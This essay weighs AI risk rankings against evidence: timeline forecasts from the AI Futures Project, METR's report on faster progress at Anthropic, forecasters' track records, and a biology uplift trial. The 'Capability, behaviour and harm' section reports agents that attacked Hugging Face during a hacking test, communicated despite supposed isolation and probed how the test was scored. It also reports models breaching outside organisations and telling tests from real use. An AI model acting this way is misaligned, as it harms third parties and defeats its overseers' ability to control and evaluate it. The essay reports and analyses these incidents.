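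The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates, and it changed them several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Some of the change came from METR's new data, and some came from Kokotajlo's judgement that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year at an 80% success rate. He had previously thought it would need three years, but a new model impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

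In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The three forecasters began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and their forecast dates moved only slightly.

Their next change was much larger and followed a METR report published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself and found no sign of a major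 obstacle in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident in the last finding.

If METR is right, the argument from automated AI research no longer rests only on prediction. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors. METR also pointed out that the index of progress covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent one look faster. It put little weight on informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. A person can save hours on programming without the company moving much faster, because someone still has to decide what to build and wait for experiments to finish.

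Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This is a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The acceleration by November was larger than their model had predicted in August, when even its most aggressive version assigned less than a 4% chance to one that large.

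Lifland and colleagues support the new forecast with several calculations, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the calculations extend recent trends at AI companies, and METR's report was the biggest single influence on the forecasters' overall judgement. If progress at Anthropic turns out to have been a temporary burst, several of the calculations will be wrong for the same reason.

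Others who worry about AI were more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thought some people were overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw a reasonable chance that a disaster would kill very large numbers of people within six months. But according to Mother Jones, even in the small community that studies these dangers, most people think such extreme risks are a few years away. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed herself, called for far more and better concrete evidence.

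The expert panel answered six months before METR's report, so some members may have changed their predicted dates since. But the panel's predictions and the AI Futures Project's were already decades apart in the spring, and there is little reason to think one redacted report closed the gap.

### Whether shorter timelines go with higher risk

In theory, an earlier date for AGI should raise AI's place on any list that covers a fixed period. Suppose two people are ranking risks over the next ten years, and both think that AGI would bring a 5% chance of catastrophe in that period if it arrived early enough. One gives a 20% chance that it will arrive that early, and the other gives 80%. The first should put the danger at 1% and the second at 4%, which could move AI from the middle of a list to the top. An early date also leaves less time to prepare, so the 5% might be higher.

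There is little evidence that people reason this way. The clearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI when the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070. The same people answered under both assumptions, so differences in temperament can't explain the change. METR (2025) used a similar design in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked participants to predict the effects on society if AI progress accelerated. The survey had only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, too few to establish how the two beliefs are related in general.

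AI Impacts' surveys provide a much messier comparison. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task moved about 13 years earlier, yet the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power stayed at 5% and the mean hardly changed. Between 2023 and 2024, the date moved only five years earlier, but the median risk estimate doubled. If timelines were driving the risk estimates, the larger shift should have had the larger effect. However, these are averages for different groups of researchers, so individuals' timelines and risk estimates could still be related.

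In the institute's 2026 panel, however, the group that expected the fastest progress was the most hopeful. Superforecasters expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. Among superforecasters, 70% thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Someone can expect a positive overall effect and still see a small chance of disaster, so this isn't a direct test of how people rate that risk, but it shows that people who expect powerful AI soon don't necessarily dread it.

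The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration largely agreed about how capable AI would become this century but disagreed about the danger. This suggests that better evidence about timelines would do little to bring them together.

Risk estimates can also change a lot without any new evidence about timelines. At the Harvard event described earlier, the median estimate of extinction or severe loss of power was 70% after a talk and discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 60% of those who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The discussion concerned a book that argues the risk is very high, and one of the book's authors also co-wrote the study. The newcomers may have learned something true, but their answers after one evening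 are a poor guide to the size of the danger.

### The forecasters' record

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
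|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single surprise would prove little, because an event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. Four surprises in the same direction look much worse, but they all depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

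The experts did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. People who expect technological progress in general will do well on AI and badly on carbon capture, so a good record in one field may partly be luck.

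Individual participants also did not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Many questions concerned rare events or slow changes, which suit such a rule, but the result is still a reason for caution about treating a forecaster's opinion as a measurement. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The most important finding for the rankings is that how accurate participants' short-term forecasts were had almost no connection with their estimates of long-term danger for any of the risks, including AI. The institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy, and the most accurate group was about as worried about extinction as the others.

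The AI specialists' better guesses about test scores make it hard for sceptics to dismiss them as poor forecasters, but don't show that they are right about extinction. Even if superforecasters fully corrected their mistake about the speed of AI, their estimates of extinction risk would probably stay lower than the specialists'. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate rose to somewhat more than 1.5%, still about half of the specialists' 3%.

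The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the project's scenario, a figure revised in July to about 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo deserve credit for making predictions precise enough to be proved wrong and for publishing the result. Their record seems a reason to treat their new dates with some caution, but not to dismiss them, since their model erred in the other direction in November.

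Newer forecasts of AI progress also look too low. In spring 2026 the institute's panel predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was less than half an hour below both medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

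*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that nobody can build up a record of predicting AGI, because it will arrive only once. It recommends regular contests on developments six to 24 months away, to discover which kinds of forecaster do best and which early signs predict later progress. These contests should improve timelines but would do much less for estimates of extinction risk, because accuracy about near-term test scores hasn't so far been associated with any particular view of the danger. The tournament's next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

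### Capability, behaviour and harm

Rankings usually do not separate evidence about AI's abilities, its behaviour and the harm it has done. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions, because a system that can do dangerous things may never do them, and misbehaviour may cause little damage. The time horizons and test scores measure only ability.

The best evidence of harmful behaviour comes from 2026. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in an incident that began during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and that they had exchanged messages although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that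 people had set up incorrectly.

These incidents are close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, because the agents took over other people's computers as a means to a narrow goal. The incidents also count against the view that language models are only tools that wait for instructions. But the developers had asked for hacking, so the agents' failure was in choosing targets and respecting limits. That is less alarming than if they had started hacking on their own. People also discovered the attacks, stopped them and published accounts of them.

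The time OpenAI staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the company says the growth picked up significantly after its response to the Hugging Face incident. This fits Carlsmith's expectation that early failures would prompt corrections, but it can't show whether those corrections will work on more capable systems. Micah Carroll, who works on this problem at OpenAI, wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that he worried efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. His comment appeared in the same month as the attack.

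The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published in February, took a middle position. It concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working without supervision. It also noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. The July incidents, which came later, appear to support the warning about autonomy, but they don't refute the conclusion about irreversible loss of control, because people regained control.

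For biological weapons, tests of knowledge can give a misleading impression of practical danger. In February 2026, the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of basic procedures, some with AI models and the internet and others with only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core series, so AI gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance.

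This result is evidence against the claim that chatbots had already turned novices into capable virologists, but it is weaker evidence about the present because participants used models from mid-2025. The trial also couldn't show how much AI helps people who already have training, and a small advantage would be hard to detect when so few participants finish. A 2026 ranking that put AI-assisted biological attacks first would need to rely on expected progress or more skilled attackers rather than on this result.

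AI has not caused a recorded mass-casualty event, whether by escaping control or by helping someone make a biological weapon. Recorded harms include break-ins, fraud and biased decisions, but nothing on the scale of a pandemic or a major war. Because the systems are so new, a few years without a catastrophe can't rule out a risk of several per cent over a century. They are much better evidence against a high risk from the systems people have already been using.

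### Do the rankings lag behind or run ahead?

One interpretation is that the rankings lag behind the evidence. The Lancet commission used probabilities from 2022, AI Impacts took 21 months to publish, and both groups in the tournament underestimated AI. The World Economic Forum's respondents kept AI around 30th place for the next two years while systems went from doing minutes of work to doing hours of it. On this reading, experts and executives expect AI to improve only a little from where it is today, and are surprised again a year later. The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions in 2026 would be an extreme case of reacting late to news that had long been available. thezvi makes this complaint about the reaction to METR's report, which he thinks added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

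This reading explains the low short-term ranks and the old probabilities well, but it doesn't explain the high ranks that came before most of the evidence. AI was already sixth on the ten-year list in 2023, when the leading model had a horizon of under four minutes, and Ord had put AI far above nuclear war in 2020.

The rankings may instead be too high for what anyone has observed. AI has killed far fewer people than tobacco or war, OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person half a day, and the best systems can't design a test that METR's staff would use. Naam's comparison and the biology trial both suggest that results on tidy problems overstate how capable AI is in messy settings. If people rank AI from test scores and vivid scenarios, they will rank it higher than the actual harm justifies. This would also help explain how an audience's median could reach 70%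 after an evening's discussion.

A ranking of future risks is meant to anticipate harm. A list that moved AGI up only after a catastrophe would be accurate, but too late to be useful. Criticizing a ranking for running ahead of harm is fair only if the list is presented as describing the present, or if its compilers treat a test score as proof that a system can cause a disaster.

Both readings can be right about different lists. AI's two-year ranks look too low if METR's estimate for Anthropic is correct and progress continues at that pace, because a two-year list from late 2026 would then cover the period in which the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher. They look about right if the expert panel's date of 2050 is closer to the truth. AI's high place on the ten-year lists depends less on exact dates, because misuse, unemployment or military accidents could justify it long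 before AGI arrives.

On extinction in particular, even perfect evidence about capabilities would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. In *AI #197*, thezvi named GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest leading model in early December 2026 and judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. Two people could accept every test result for that model and still put AI at opposite ends of the list of risks if they disagree about whether people can control such systems.
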